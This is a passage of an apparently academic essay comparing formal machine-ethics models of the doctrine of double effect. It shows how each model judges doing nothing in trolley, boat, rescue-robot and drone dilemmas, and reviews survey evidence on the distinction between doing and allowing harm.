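The same choice of symbol matters for other principles. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, use a similar kind of model for Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. In one example, Alice is drowning and Bob can either "rescue" or "refrain":

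$$\text{drown} := \text{accident} \wedge \neg\text{rescue}$$

On the stricter of Lindner and Bentzen's two readings, an action treats someone as a means if anything it causes affects that person, and it is then permitted only if it has a goal that benefits them. "Refrain" appears in no equation, so it causes nothing and is permitted. To require the rescue, Lindner and Bentzen add a second principle, which selects the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. If they had evaluated ¬rescue instead of "refrain", the stricter reading alone would have forbidden Bob to stand by, because not rescuing Alice causes her to drown and Bob has no goal that benefits her.

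### A comparison with no action in it

The two symbols behave differently because the but-for test compares them with different things. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes how HERA works out the consequences with an action set to true, then again with that action set to false. Everything else about the choice stays the same, so no other action takes its place.

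When HERA tests throwing the switch, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both false in the comparison world, so the agent neither throws nor refrains. No option in the model matches this world, since every option contains exactly one action. But *a*₂ has no effects, so the train behaves as if the agent had refrained. In effect, the test compares every action, including refraining, with doing nothing, which makes the null action the default. Refraining changes nothing in this comparison, so it can never cause harm in these models, whatever the train does.

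Testing ¬*a*₁ produces a different comparison world, in which *a*₁ becomes true while *a*₂ stays true, so the agent both throws the switch and refrains from throwing it. This contradiction causes no problem, again because *a*₂ has no effects, and the comparison is now with throwing the switch.

Suppose a modeller writes the second equation as *c*₂ := *a*₂. In every option, *a*₂ and ¬*a*₁ have the same truth value, so the new model predicts the same deaths as the old one. But in the world with no action, nobody dies, so refraining causes five deaths in the new model. Throwing the switch causes one death and no longer saves anyone, because the five would have lived if the agent had done neither.

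| Symbol for refraining | Equation for the five deaths | Sum for refraining | Sum for throwing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a*₂ | *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ | 0, from no consequences | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| ¬*a*₁ | *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ | −5 + 1 = −4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| *a*₂ | *c*₂ := *a*₂ | −5 | −1 |

The equation in the last row is wrong for a bystander, because the train reaches the five even if the bystander does nothing. It is closer to the case of Foot's tram driver, who has to take one track or the other. But double effect then forbids both tracks, whereas Foot says the driver should do the least injury.

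A different version of the fifth condition makes the choice of symbol matter less. In the smart-home model, Dennis adds up every consequence that holds, whether or not the action caused it. If we list survivals as separate consequences, standing by at the switch scores −5 + 1 = −4 in every row. But proportionality then no longer distinguishes between harm the agent does and harm the agent allows.

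HERA's default comes from how its test removes an action. A modeller can instead state the default explicitly, for example by ranking situations by how normal they are or by setting a default utility, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do in defining harm.

### Three options and a rescue robot

Lindner and colleagues note that ¬*a*₁ is not enough to represent refraining when there are more than two options. Bentzen had earlier modelled a dilemma that shows why, taken from an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course slides summarise the experiment. A robot protects people, played by other robots, who are about to move into a dangerous area. It steps in front of them, which causes slight discomfort and makes them turn away. When two people are equally far off, the robot may dither between them and save neither.

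Winfield's robot counts standing still as one of its possible actions. Under the rule in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, the robot first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, it may take any action that is safe for itself. If not, it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the person. When someone is walking into a hole, the robot therefore blocks their way instead of standing still.

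Bentzen applied double effect to this case in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), using a formal model with actions, causes, intentions and utilities. The principle permits an action if a certain formula is true in the model, and HERA later adopted this approach. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen adds that such a causal network can distinguish agents who influence a consequence from bystanders who do not. In setting out HERA's do-no-harm principle, the Edinburgh slides treat an inactive agent like a bystander, describing inaction as neutral in itself and free of negative consequences. On this view, the rescue robot harms nobody by not intervening, even if both people walk into danger.

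We can work through the case with HERA's 2017 definitions. Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the two rescues, and let "stay" be a third action that appears in no equation. Person A comes to harm unless the agent performs *r*_A, and person B comes to harm unless the agent performs *r*_B. Harm counts −1 and safety +1, and we ignore the discomfort for now.

Rescuing A makes A safe. It doesn't cause the harm to B, who would still come to harm if we removed that rescue and put nothing in its place. The sum is 1, so double effect permits rescuing A and, by the same reasoning, rescuing B. If the test replaced the rescue of A with the rescue of B, rescuing A would be a cause of B's harm, the sum would be 1 − 1 = 0, and neither rescue would pass. The discomfort matters only if it makes people turn back, because it would then be a bad means to a good end and the fourth condition would forbid both rescues.

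Not rescuing A (¬*r*_A) is a poor way to represent inactivity, because ¬*r*_A is also true when the robot is rescuing B. HERA still counts it as a cause of A's harm in that case, because it tests causation by making *r*_A true while leaving *r*_B true, as if the robot could rescue both people at once. A judgment based on ¬*r*_A would therefore fault the robot that saves B for not also saving A, which it could not have done.

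Real inactivity would be the combination "not *r*_A and not *r*_B". But HERA's but-for test takes only single literals as causes, and the negation of this combination, "*r*_A or *r*_B", is true with either rescue or both, each of which gives a different comparison world. The alternative is an ordinary causal model with one variable for the agent's choice and a value for each option. (*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) also treats the choice of action as representable in an ordinary causal model.) Changing the value then always replaces one option with another, so every world contains an action. The modeller still has to choose which other option to use for the comparison.

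The dithering robot doesn't fit any of the three options well. It keeps moving, and it has not chosen to leave both people in danger, so it neither stays still nor refrains. The model would still have to record its behaviour as "stay".

### A man who would have died anyway

In the boat dilemma, *a*₁ is throwing the biggest person overboard. The consequences are that the boat sinks (*c*₁), that he dies (*c*₂) and that the other three die (*c*₃):

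$$c_1 := \neg a_1, \qquad c_2 := a_1 \vee c_1, \qquad c_3 := c_1$$

The man thrown overboard would die whatever the crew did. Throwing him is worse for nobody and better for the other three people, so the Pareto principle forbids refraining. The throw is also not a but-for cause of his death, because without it he would have drowned with the others. It causes only the survival of the three, which counts as +3, so double effect permits it.

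Lindner and colleagues use the missing causal link to explain why the throw does not break the fourth condition, but they don't need it. That condition concerns whether his death causes the rescue. If we make *c*₂ false while he is overboard, the boat still floats and the three still live, because the loss of his weight saves them. Counting his death would not change the proportionality result either, since −1 + 3 = 2.

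The missing link does matter for the do-no-harm principle. It forbids the bystander to throw the switch, because the person on the side track would otherwise have lived, but it permits the crew to throw a man into the sea, because he would have died anyway.

If the crew's refraining is judged through ¬*a*₁, not throwing him causes the boat to sink and the other three to die, for a sum of −3. It does not cause his death, because he would also have died if they had thrown him. So neither throwing him nor not throwing him counts as a cause of his death.

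This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect before another can. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledged in 2018 that the but-for test fails in such cases, and gave the example of someone who shoots a person already dying of poison. Joseph Halpern's fuller definition of causation lets the test hold other facts fixed as they actually were. If the crew throws the man overboard, the boat does not sink. If that fact is held fixed and the throw is removed, he lives, so by this definition the throw caused his death. The 2017 paper sets such definitions aside as irrelevant to its purposes, although they give a different answer from the but-for test in its own boat dilemma. With Halpern's definition, do-no-harm would forbid the throw, but double effect would still permit it.

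## Doing nothing as an empty action

HERA tests an action by removing it and putting nothing in its place, which produces a world that matches none of the agent's options. A planning model can avoid this by making "nothing" one of those options. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) presents such a model. It evaluates whole plans, which are sequences of actions that a program assembles to reach a goal.

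### Chosen actions and timed events

A planning task in this model has variables, an initial state, a goal and actions. A *fact* gives one variable a value, such as "lever = left". Each action has preconditions, and its effects may depend on the state it occurs in.

The agent chooses some of the actions, and others are outside events, which happen automatically at fixed times if their preconditions hold. The agent's actions always include the *empty action*, written ε, which has no preconditions and no effects. If a plan ends before the last outside event, the model pads it with empty actions. The "empty plan" therefore consists of ε repeated until the last outside event has happened.

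At the switch, the agent can either do nothing or pull the lever, which initially points toward the five. An outside event called "advance" occurs at times 1 and 2. The first advance moves the tram onto the track that the lever selects, and the second kills whoever is on that track. An agent who wants to save the five has to pull the lever at time 0.

If the agent performs the empty action ε instead, the lever stays where it is and the tram keeps moving. The omission rules of Berreby and colleagues could not represent this, because under those rules the train stayed in place whenever the agent failed to act.

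### Do-no-harm

Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle asks whether the agent could have avoided a harm by skipping part of the plan. Let *s*(π) be the final state of plan π and *u*(*f*) the utility of fact *f*. Let Skip(π) be the set of plans that result from replacing any subset of π's actions with ε. A plan π is permissible under this condition:

$$\text{for every } f \text{ with } s(\pi) \models f \text{ and } u(f)<0:\quad s(\pi') \models f \ \text{ for all } \pi' \in \text{Skip}(\pi)$$

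The condition is that every bad fact in the final state would still be there whichever actions the agent left out. Pulling the lever fails this condition because the one person would live if the agent did not pull it. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails for the same reason.

The empty plan passes in both cases and would pass in any other, because all its actions are already empty. Replacing some of them with ε gives back the same plan and the same final state, no matter how many people are on the track or how easily the agent could have saved them.

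The principle compares a plan both with doing nothing and with carrying out only part of the plan. Suppose the tram reaches the switch one step later, so that the agent has time to pull the lever twice. The second pull undoes the first and the five die, as they would under the empty plan. But if the agent had skipped either pull, the five would have lived. The double pull is therefore impermissible, even though the empty plan is permissible and has the same outcome. Lindner and colleagues intended this kind of result because they do not want an agent to remedy a harm and then bring it back.

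When skipping an action leaves a later one without its preconditions, the modified plan skips the later one too. Read literally, the rule for this copies the old state forward without applying the outside events due at that step. Suppose an agent unlocks the switch hut, walks in and touches nothing, and the five die. If we skip the unlocking, the agent cannot walk in, so the model copies the state forward at the step when the tram should hit the five. They survive in the modified plan, so the principle forbids walking into the hut. Replacing the impossible action with ε, which is presumably what Lindner and colleagues meant, removes this problem.

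### The Asimovian principle

A second principle, the Asimovian principle, is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A plan is permissible under this principle only if, for each bad fact in its final state, no alternative plan avoids that fact. The alternatives can include actions not in the original plan.

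The empty plan is no longer automatically permissible. In the switch case, it leaves five people dead, and pulling the lever would have saved them. If the lever were locked, no alternative would save them, so doing nothing would be permissible. This fits the idea that an agent omits only what they could have done.

Pulling the lever also fails, because the empty plan avoids the death of the one. The principle considers each harm separately, without weighing it against others, so one avoidable death rules out a plan. In the footbridge case, pushing the man fails because he dies, and the empty plan fails because the other five die. Lindner and colleagues accept that neither trolley case has a permissible plan. An agent that followed the principle strictly could not choose any plan, but the tram would keep moving, so in practice the result would be the same as choosing the empty plan.

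Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes do-no-harm, because if no alternative avoids a harm, no shortened version of the plan avoids it either.

### Why judging inaction costs more

The two principles also differ in how much computation it takes to check them. To show that a plan violates do-no-harm, one can name a harmful fact and a set of actions to skip, then run the shortened plan to confirm that the harm is gone. Finding the right set may be difficult, since a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets, but checking it is quick. Problems in which every "no" answer has a quick check of this kind form the class *co-NP*. Lindner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

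Checking a plan against the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. It includes all of co-NP and is probably larger. The extra difficulty arises because an alternative plan may use any available action, in any order and any number of times, whereas a shortened plan is never longer than the original. With 30 two-valued variables there are more than a billion possible states, and the shortest harmless plan may pass through a large share of them. Even writing that plan down as evidence against the original could take too long.

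The proof of this result applies the empty plan to an arbitrary planning problem, with the added assumption that it is bad for the goal to remain unachieved. If the goal does not hold at the start, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would achieve it. (One sentence of the proof mistakenly has "permissible" here.) To decide whether it may do nothing, a program must therefore find out whether such a plan exists. Under do-no-harm, it can approve the empty plan without computing anything.

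Checking whether a plan satisfies double effect is co-NP-complete, as is checking do-no-harm. The means condition is the difficult part, because the program must try deleting a bad effect from different subsets of the plan's actions. None of the conditions requires comparing the plan with alternatives. If we added a duty to look for a less harmful way to achieve the same good, the program would have to search through alternative plans.

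### The double-effect verdict on the empty plan

The planning version of double effect adapts HERA's five conditions to whole plans. The first condition applies to every action in the plan. In the second and third, the goal replaces the agent's intentions, so it must contain something good and nothing bad. The fourth forbids a bad fact from being a means to a fact in the goal. The fifth requires the values of all facts in the final state, whether or not the plan caused them, to add up to more than zero.

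Lindner and colleagues apply these conditions to pulling and pushing but not to the empty plan. A plan in their model has to reach the goal, and the empty plan does not save the five, so it is not strictly a plan. But they judge it under their other principles, so we can apply double effect to it too.

The first condition requires the empty action to be neutral. An earlier workshop version, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), also titled *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, treats remaining inactive as neutral in itself. The goal, that the five are alive, satisfies the second and third conditions. The empty plan satisfies the fourth because it has no effects to delete. It fails the remaining condition, on total utility, because with the same utilities as in HERA's switch case it ends in a state worth 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling the lever passes this condition because it ends in a state worth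 5 − 1 = 4.

HERA's table lists only "N/A" for refraining, whereas in this model the verdict on refraining depends on who is on the tracks. With one person on the main track and five on the side track, the empty plan scores 4 and can pass.

The model's verdict can depend on why someone stands by, since an agent's goal need not be something their actions bring about. If Rachels's Jones has his cousin's death as his goal, the ban on bad goals forbids him to watch the boy drown. In HERA's 2017 models, Jones could not have that intention. The means condition is weaker because it deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. When someone lets Foot's beggar starve for the sake of research, the starvation is an outside event, so the condition does not count the death as a means. Only the total could then forbid letting the beggar die, and it would not if the research saved enough lives.

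In the footbridge case, staying put has a value of 1 − 5 = −4 and fails. Pushing the man has a value of 4 but fails the first and fourth conditions. Double effect therefore forbids both options, although most defenders of the doctrine would tell the agent to stay put.

A more general fault of the fifth condition is that it counts every fact in the final state, including facts that have nothing to do with the agent. For example, it would count harm worth −10 that a landslide in another valley has already caused, even if nobody near the switch can do anything about it. It would also count an unrelated benefit worth +10 in the same valley.

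| Elsewhere in the world | Total after pulling | Total after the empty plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing relevant | 4 (passes) | −4 (fails) |
| Unrelated harm of −10 | −6 (fails) | −14 (fails) |
| Unrelated good of +10 | 14 (passes) | 6 (passes) |

The landslide makes it impermissible to save the five, and the good news makes it permissible to let them die. A modeller can avoid this by leaving the other valley out of the model, but then the verdict depends on which facts the modeller includes.

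An obvious remedy is to subtract the value of the default trajectory, which is the final state of the empty plan. Pulling the lever then scores 4 − (−4) = 8 whatever happened in the other valley. But the empty plan now scores 0 in every situation, because its value is subtracted from itself. The subtraction removes the irrelevant facts that a total for the whole state counts, but it also removes that total's ability to distinguish a harmless omission from a terrible one.

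### Counting only what an action changes

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a relative total. Their *deontic cognitive event calculus* adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, an action α at time *t* satisfies proportionality if:

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

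Here α_I is the set of fluents the action initiates, α_T the set it terminates, and μ(*f*, *y*) the utility of fluent *f* at time *y*. *H* is the time horizon and γ is the positive threshold. The landslide does not matter, because the action neither starts nor ends it.

An empty action initiates and terminates nothing, so it scores 0, which can never exceed a positive threshold. If we treat waiting as an empty action, double effect forbids waiting both at the trolley switch and on a deserted railway.

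It is also unclear how saved lives enter the sum in the simulations. Two people are on the main track and a third is on the side track. Each death has utility −1, every other fluent has utility 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Diverting the trolley initiates the third person's death, which contributes −1 at every later step. The other two people stay alive, but being alive has utility 0, and the action cannot terminate their deaths in the ordinary sense because those deaths never begin. On a literal reading, the sum is therefore negative and diverting the trolley fails. If we count only the direct effects of the switch, which are on the trolley's position, the sum is 0 and diverting still fails.

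Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nevertheless report that diverting the trolley complies with double effect, and that pushing the third person onto the track fails only the means condition. Their result follows if a prevented death counts as a terminated one. Each step after all the deaths have happened, or would have happened, then contributes −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above the threshold. Another of their conditions needs the same reading. It requires the agent to intend at least one good effect that the action initiates, or the end of at least one bad effect.

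To identify which deaths the action prevented, the program needs a prediction of what would have happened without it. The paper lists separate running times for simulations with "no action" and with the action performed, which suggests such a comparison, but it never defines one. If the program works this way, the null action is the default, and waiting scores 0 because the program compares it with itself.

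The simulations include a reason against waiting, but it is not part of the sum. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the agent an obligation to save the two people on the main track and derive the agent's intention from it. An agent who waits does not fulfil this obligation, but none of the double-effect conditions directly tests for that.

The follow-up paper *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the harmful action. It defines the preferred situation as one with at least one action that is not forbidden, initiates nothing bad and terminates nothing good. Waiting is such an action wherever it is not forbidden, so in a model with an empty action, a situation with another runaway trolley would count as preferred.

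The positive threshold only partly helps with a case from Pruss (2025), in *The badness of non-intentional harming*. Alice is driving a trolley, and there is one stranger on each of the two tracks ahead. If she does nothing, the trolley takes the left track, but the right track would get her to her destination three minutes sooner. She turns right, which seems wrong to Pruss even if she also intends to save the person on the left. Suppose the three minutes are worth 0.1. In the planning model, turning gives 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 and passes, while staying on course gives 0 and fails, so double effect permits only the turn. A threshold of 0.5 would correctly block the turn, but it would also block staying on course, leaving Alice with no permitted option.

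### The drone dilemma

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) treats inaction as a full option with its own consequences. Its program evaluates decisions instead of actions, so that it can also evaluate a choice not to intervene. Each decision leads to an event, which changes the facts. In the footbridge case, "do nothing" leads to the event "trolley hits five people". The paper rates the decision itself as neutral.

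Their version of double effect has three rules, which concern the nature of the decision, the means and proportionality. On the footbridge, doing nothing fails only the proportionality rule, while pushing the man fails only the other two. The program therefore classifies both decisions as unacceptable, as our calculation for the planning model did.

Bonnemains and colleagues also add a fact about the agent, "not become a murderer", to the good results of doing nothing. They do not recompute the verdict, but doing nothing can pass the third rule if the modeller considers five deaths proportionate to the agent's remaining innocent. The doing/allowing distinction would then come from the value that the modeller has assigned to the agent's innocence.

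Their main example is a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile with its body, but then it cannot destroy the launcher. If it continues its mission instead, the missile harms the civilians.

Bonnemains and colleagues state that doing nothing is always a possible decision, but they give the drone in their example only two options, "interpose itself" and "pursue goal". Letting the missile hit is a consequence of pursuing the goal. They rate both decisions as good, so what would be an omission in another model is part of a good act with a bad result in theirs.

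The program forbids the drone to block the missile, because the drone's destruction would be the means of saving the civilians. Whether the drone may continue depends on how the third rule compares sets of facts. One criterion requires each negative fact to be justified by a positive fact. The modellers assume that the factory's safety justifies the harm to the civilians, so the drone may continue. The other criterion requires each positive fact to justify at least one negative fact. An undamaged drone does not justify harm to humans, so the drone may not continue, and double effect then forbids both options. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about the ban on self-sacrifice and suggest that people might expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

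We can add the missing option by letting the drone hover and do neither. (Hovering takes constant control, and a vehicle already in motion would keep moving on an empty command.) The missile then harms the civilians, the launcher survives and the factory remains under threat. The drone's safety is the only positive fact left, so hovering fails the first criterion. It passes the second if the drone's safety justifies at least one negative fact. Bonnemains and colleagues do not say whether the drone's safety would justify failing the mission, but if it did, hovering would pass this criterion regardless of the harm to the civilians.

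Comparing the mission with hovering also changes how we judge it. Compared with blocking the missile, continuing the mission harms the civilians. Compared with hovering, it harms no civilians and protects the factory, since the missile was already on its way. The program counts all the facts that follow from a decision instead of making either comparison, so its total for the mission includes the harm to the civilians. A total measured relative to hovering as the default would leave that harm out, so continuing the mission would need no justification.

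## How double-effect rules build in a doing/allowing distinction

The encodings disagree about a bystander who leaves the switch alone, although the five people die in all of them.

| Encoding | Verdict on doing nothing | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2015 program | Not an option | The agent must throw the switch or push |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2017 rules, with waiting added as an act | Permitted | No rule forbids it |
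| Pereira and Saptawijaya, "watching" | Permitted, but ranked below throwing | Five deaths exceed one |
| Lindner and colleagues, HERA, with a variable for refraining | Not applicable | Refraining causes nothing |
| Lindner and colleagues, HERA, with refraining as "not throwing" | Forbidden | −5 + 1 = −4 |
| *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, with an empty action | Not compliant | 0 does not exceed the threshold |
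| Lindner and colleagues, planning model | Forbidden | The final state is worth −4 |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2018 omissions with the 2015 proportionality rules | Forbidden or permitted | Depends on which automatic event goes first |
| Bonnemains and colleagues, "do nothing" | Forbidden | Five deaths outweigh one survival |

The modellers gave few of these verdicts. They did give "not applicable" and rank watching below throwing. Bonnemains and colleagues judged the option of doing nothing in the footbridge case, where it has the same outcome as in the switch case. The other verdicts come from applying the published conditions to an option that the modellers left out or did not judge.

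### Two premises and what follows from them

Two modelling decisions explain much of the disagreement:

1. The conditions of double effect count only the harm that an action causes.
2. Doing nothing causes no harm, because the modeller gives it no effects.

Together they imply that an agent must justify harm it brings about but never has to justify allowing the same harm. This doing/allowing distinction is more extreme than Foot's or Quinn's, since it holds no matter how many people die.

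The conditions count only caused harm in the 2015 and 2017 programs, in HERA and in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The planning model's proportionality condition instead adds up everything in the final state, and Bonnemains and colleagues count every fact that follows from a decision. Lindner and colleagues note that the distinction between doing and allowing is relevant to their do-no-harm principle because the principle considers only the causal consequences of an action.

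HERA's variable for refraining and the planning model's empty action have no effects. Nor does waiting in the 2015 and 2017 programs, if the modeller adds it as an act and declares no effects for it. By contrast, "watching", "not throwing", the 2018 omissions and Bonnemains and colleagues' "do nothing" all lead to the five deaths.

The argument works only if both premises hold. Only the second holds in the planning model, and only the first holds for HERA's "not throwing". In both cases, the five deaths still count against doing nothing.

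Where both premises hold, the five people still affect the verdict on throwing the switch, because their survival adds 5 to HERA's total for that action. Their deaths subtract nothing from the total for refraining, so failing to save them doesn't count against the agent.

Whether doing nothing is permissible still depends on how the program treats conduct without effects. Under the 2017 rules, an action is permissible unless some rule forbids it, so waiting is permissible. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* requires a benefit above a positive threshold, so waiting fails. HERA's table gives no verdict. All three results would be the same with fifty people on the main track or with nobody there. This suggests checking any encoding by varying the number of people the agent could save and seeing whether the verdict on doing nothing ever changes.

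### Renaming the same conduct

If "doing nothing has no effects" simply recorded a fact about the world, a new name for doing nothing should not change the verdict. To test this in the 2015 program, suppose a bystander stands next to the lever without touching it, and we add this to the agent's options as an action called "wait" that has no effects. No rule derives "impermissible", so the program permits waiting.

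Now call the same conduct "hold the switch straight", and give it the effect that the train stays on the main track. In the program's notation, that takes two statements:

$$\text{Effect}(\text{hold},\ \text{on}(\text{train},\text{main}(1))) \qquad \text{Effect}(\text{hold},\ \text{neg}(\text{on}(\text{train},\text{side}(0))))$$

Both describe the situation correctly. One step later, the train is on section 1 of the main track, not the side track. Its automatic run also takes it to section 1, so its journey is the same as before and it reaches the five at step 4.

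The verdict is different, though, because the program now finds a causal chain that starts with the holding, passes through the train's position on section 1 and its later runs, and ends in the crash that kills the five. Holding also ends "the train is on side 0", so the program counts holding as preventing the crash on the side track. Five deaths outweigh the one prevented, so holding the switch straight is impermissible.

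| Name of the conduct | Declared effects | What happens | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | None | Five die at step 4 | Permitted |
| Hold the switch straight | Train is on main 1 | Five die at step 4 | Permitted |
| Hold the switch straight | Train is on main 1 and not on side 0 | Five die at step 4 | Forbidden |

In the middle row, where only one effect is declared, holding the switch does nothing but harm. Surprisingly, the program permits it, because the 2015 proportionality rules apply only to actions with both a good and a bad effect. Berreby and colleagues noted in 2017 that double effect does not cover purely harmful actions, and they recommended combining it with a principle that forbids them. Without that principle, the program forbids holding the switch only once a benefit is added to the description.

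The program is open to renaming because it counts a fluent as a consequence of any event that starts it, even if another event would have started it anyway. Berreby and colleagues had a good reason to define consequences this way, since if Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, she is responsible for the damage even if Billy was standing by with a second rock. But the definition also makes the bystander a cause of deaths that the train's motion would have produced.

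The result isn't due to a careless choice of effects either. The declared effects concern the train's movement rather than anyone's life, as Sarmiento and colleagues recommend. They warn that a model with deaths as direct effects goes wrong as soon as other agents can act. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the train arrives, such a model still attributes that death to the agent at the switch.

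A misleading description is less likely to change HERA's result, because HERA tests what would have happened without the action. Renaming refraining changes nothing unless the modeller also rewrites the equations so that the train stays on the main track only if the agent holds the switch. That would be false of an ordinary switch, whose lever stays where it is when nobody touches it, but true of one with a spring that sets it to the side track whenever nobody holds it. The spring would reverse the results for the two options, since standing motionless with a hand on the lever would cause five deaths and one survival, for a total of −4, and throwing the switch would cause nothing.

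This partly defends HERA, because its verdict changes only when the modeller makes a different factual claim about the switch. But that claim is about what happens when the agent neither throws nor holds the switch, which is not one of the model's options. A modeller who got the claim wrong would still predict the right deaths for each option, and so might never notice the mistake.

In the planning model, the final state is worth −4 whether the bystander's choice is called "waiting" or "holding the switch straight."

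### Is the distinction a fault?

Perhaps nobody should expect double effect to judge inaction. Mangan's conditions specify when a good end justifies an act with a bad effect, and an agent who performs no such act has nothing to justify. HERA's "not applicable" fits this view, which seems a fair account of how people usually use the doctrine. But a program then needs a third output besides "permitted" and "forbidden", and whatever acts on that output must not treat it as permission. Lindner and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they call refraining permissible in their text.

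The view that refraining causes nothing also exempts some conduct that the doctrine ought to cover. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, describe a man called Jeff, who could pull a lever to stop someone from dropping off a footbridge. Jeff leaves the lever alone so that a runaway boxcar will hit the person and slow down, which saves five people further along the track. He uses a death as a means, which double effect forbids. But on this view his refraining causes no harm, so the means condition does not apply.

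Another defence handles omissions with a separate duty to rescue, as Lindner and Bentzen do in their Kantian model. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* could include such a duty, since it already gives the agent an obligation to save the people on the main track and rules out forbidden actions. If a modeller added a rule that forbids waiting whenever it breaks that obligation, the model would rule out waiting at the switch because of the agent's obligation to the people on the track.

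The duty to rescue needs an exception for rescues that require an impermissible harm. Without it, the agent in the footbridge case would have no permissible option, because the new rule would forbid waiting and the means condition would forbid pushing. The exception is close to Foot's ranking of the duty not to injure above the duty to bring aid. It reintroduces the doing/allowing distinction, but as an explicit rule that readers of the program can dispute.

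A modeller may also think the distinction is correct. Berreby and colleagues wrote in 2015 that acting and omitting to act do not carry equal causal weight. They preferred the event calculus to structural causal models partly because they thought it better at telling the two apart. Someone who agrees could state the difference as a number. Let λ be the weight of a death the agent allows, where a death the agent causes has weight 1. If we otherwise follow HERA's arithmetic for "not throwing", the totals are:

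| People on main track / side track | Total for throwing | Total for refraining | Refraining passes if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 1 | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5λ | λ < 1/5 |
| 5 / 5 | −5 + 5 = 0 | 5 − 5λ | λ < 1 |
| 5,000 / 1 | −1 + 5,000 = 4,999 | 1 − 5,000λ | λ < 1/5,000 |

With five people on each track, even a slight discount on allowed deaths gives Kamm's verdict that the agent must leave the switch alone. Only a much steeper discount excuses a bystander who lets five die to spare one. Giving inaction no effects is equivalent to setting λ to 0, which would also excuse the bystander in the last row. A single weight is a crude version of Foot's view, since she ranks duties and does not discount deaths, but the modeller has to choose and defend its value.

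Consequentialists would insist on λ = 1 because they judge identical outcomes the same way whether an action or an omission led to them. Berreby and colleagues observe that a real moral difference between actions and omissions would challenge consequentialism. Even with λ = 1, a consequentialist would still object to double effect, because the means condition forbids pushing someone off the footbridge to save five lives. A consequentialist has more reason to use HERA's utilitarian principle.

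### What people judge

Programmers often cite experiments in support of double effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites Cushman and colleagues as evidence that the doctrine plays a prominent role in ordinary moral decisions. But Cushman and colleagues also tested the doing/allowing distinction, separately from intention.

Cushman and colleagues analysed the answers of 332 visitors to a website. Each participant read 32 scenarios and rated the main character's harmful act or omission from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). The researchers built 18 pairs of scenarios, with a single difference within each pair. In six pairs the difference was whether the character acted or failed to act, in six whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and in six whether the harm involved physical contact with the victim.

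The action pair matches Jeff with Evan, who has the same purpose as Jeff but pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar. The intention pair matches Evan with Dennis, who pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track.

Afterwards, participants explained some of their answers. The researchers called an explanation sufficient if it named a real difference between the two scenarios that could account for the ratings.

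| | Action or omission | Means or side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean differences in rating | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 |
| Average of the six differences | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Sufficient explanations | 81% | 32% |
| Explanations that expressed uncertainty | 5% | 22% |
| Explanations that denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% |

So people do judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, even when the intention is the same. In the boxcar scenarios this mattered at least as much as intention. Participants rated Jeff 0.70 points above Evan and Dennis 0.50 points above Evan. That puts Jeff, who lets a man die as a means, slightly ahead of Dennis, who kills one as a side effect. (The researchers did not test that last difference.)

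These results favour a weight for allowed harm below 1, but not a weight of 0. Participants judged two control scenarios, about killing five people or letting them die when an alternative with no downside was available. Cushman and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who called either permissible. Under the 2017 rules, letting the five die would be permissible if waiting were declared as an act without effects.

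Most participants who distinguished actions from omissions could explain why, so users would probably recognise the principle if a program stated it. However, the researchers asked for explanations only from people whose ratings fitted the principle, and the participants were volunteers fluent in English, a quarter of whom had studied moral philosophy. The ratings also do not show that the distinction is justified. Psychologists often call it "omission bias", and a consequentialist would agree that it is a bias.

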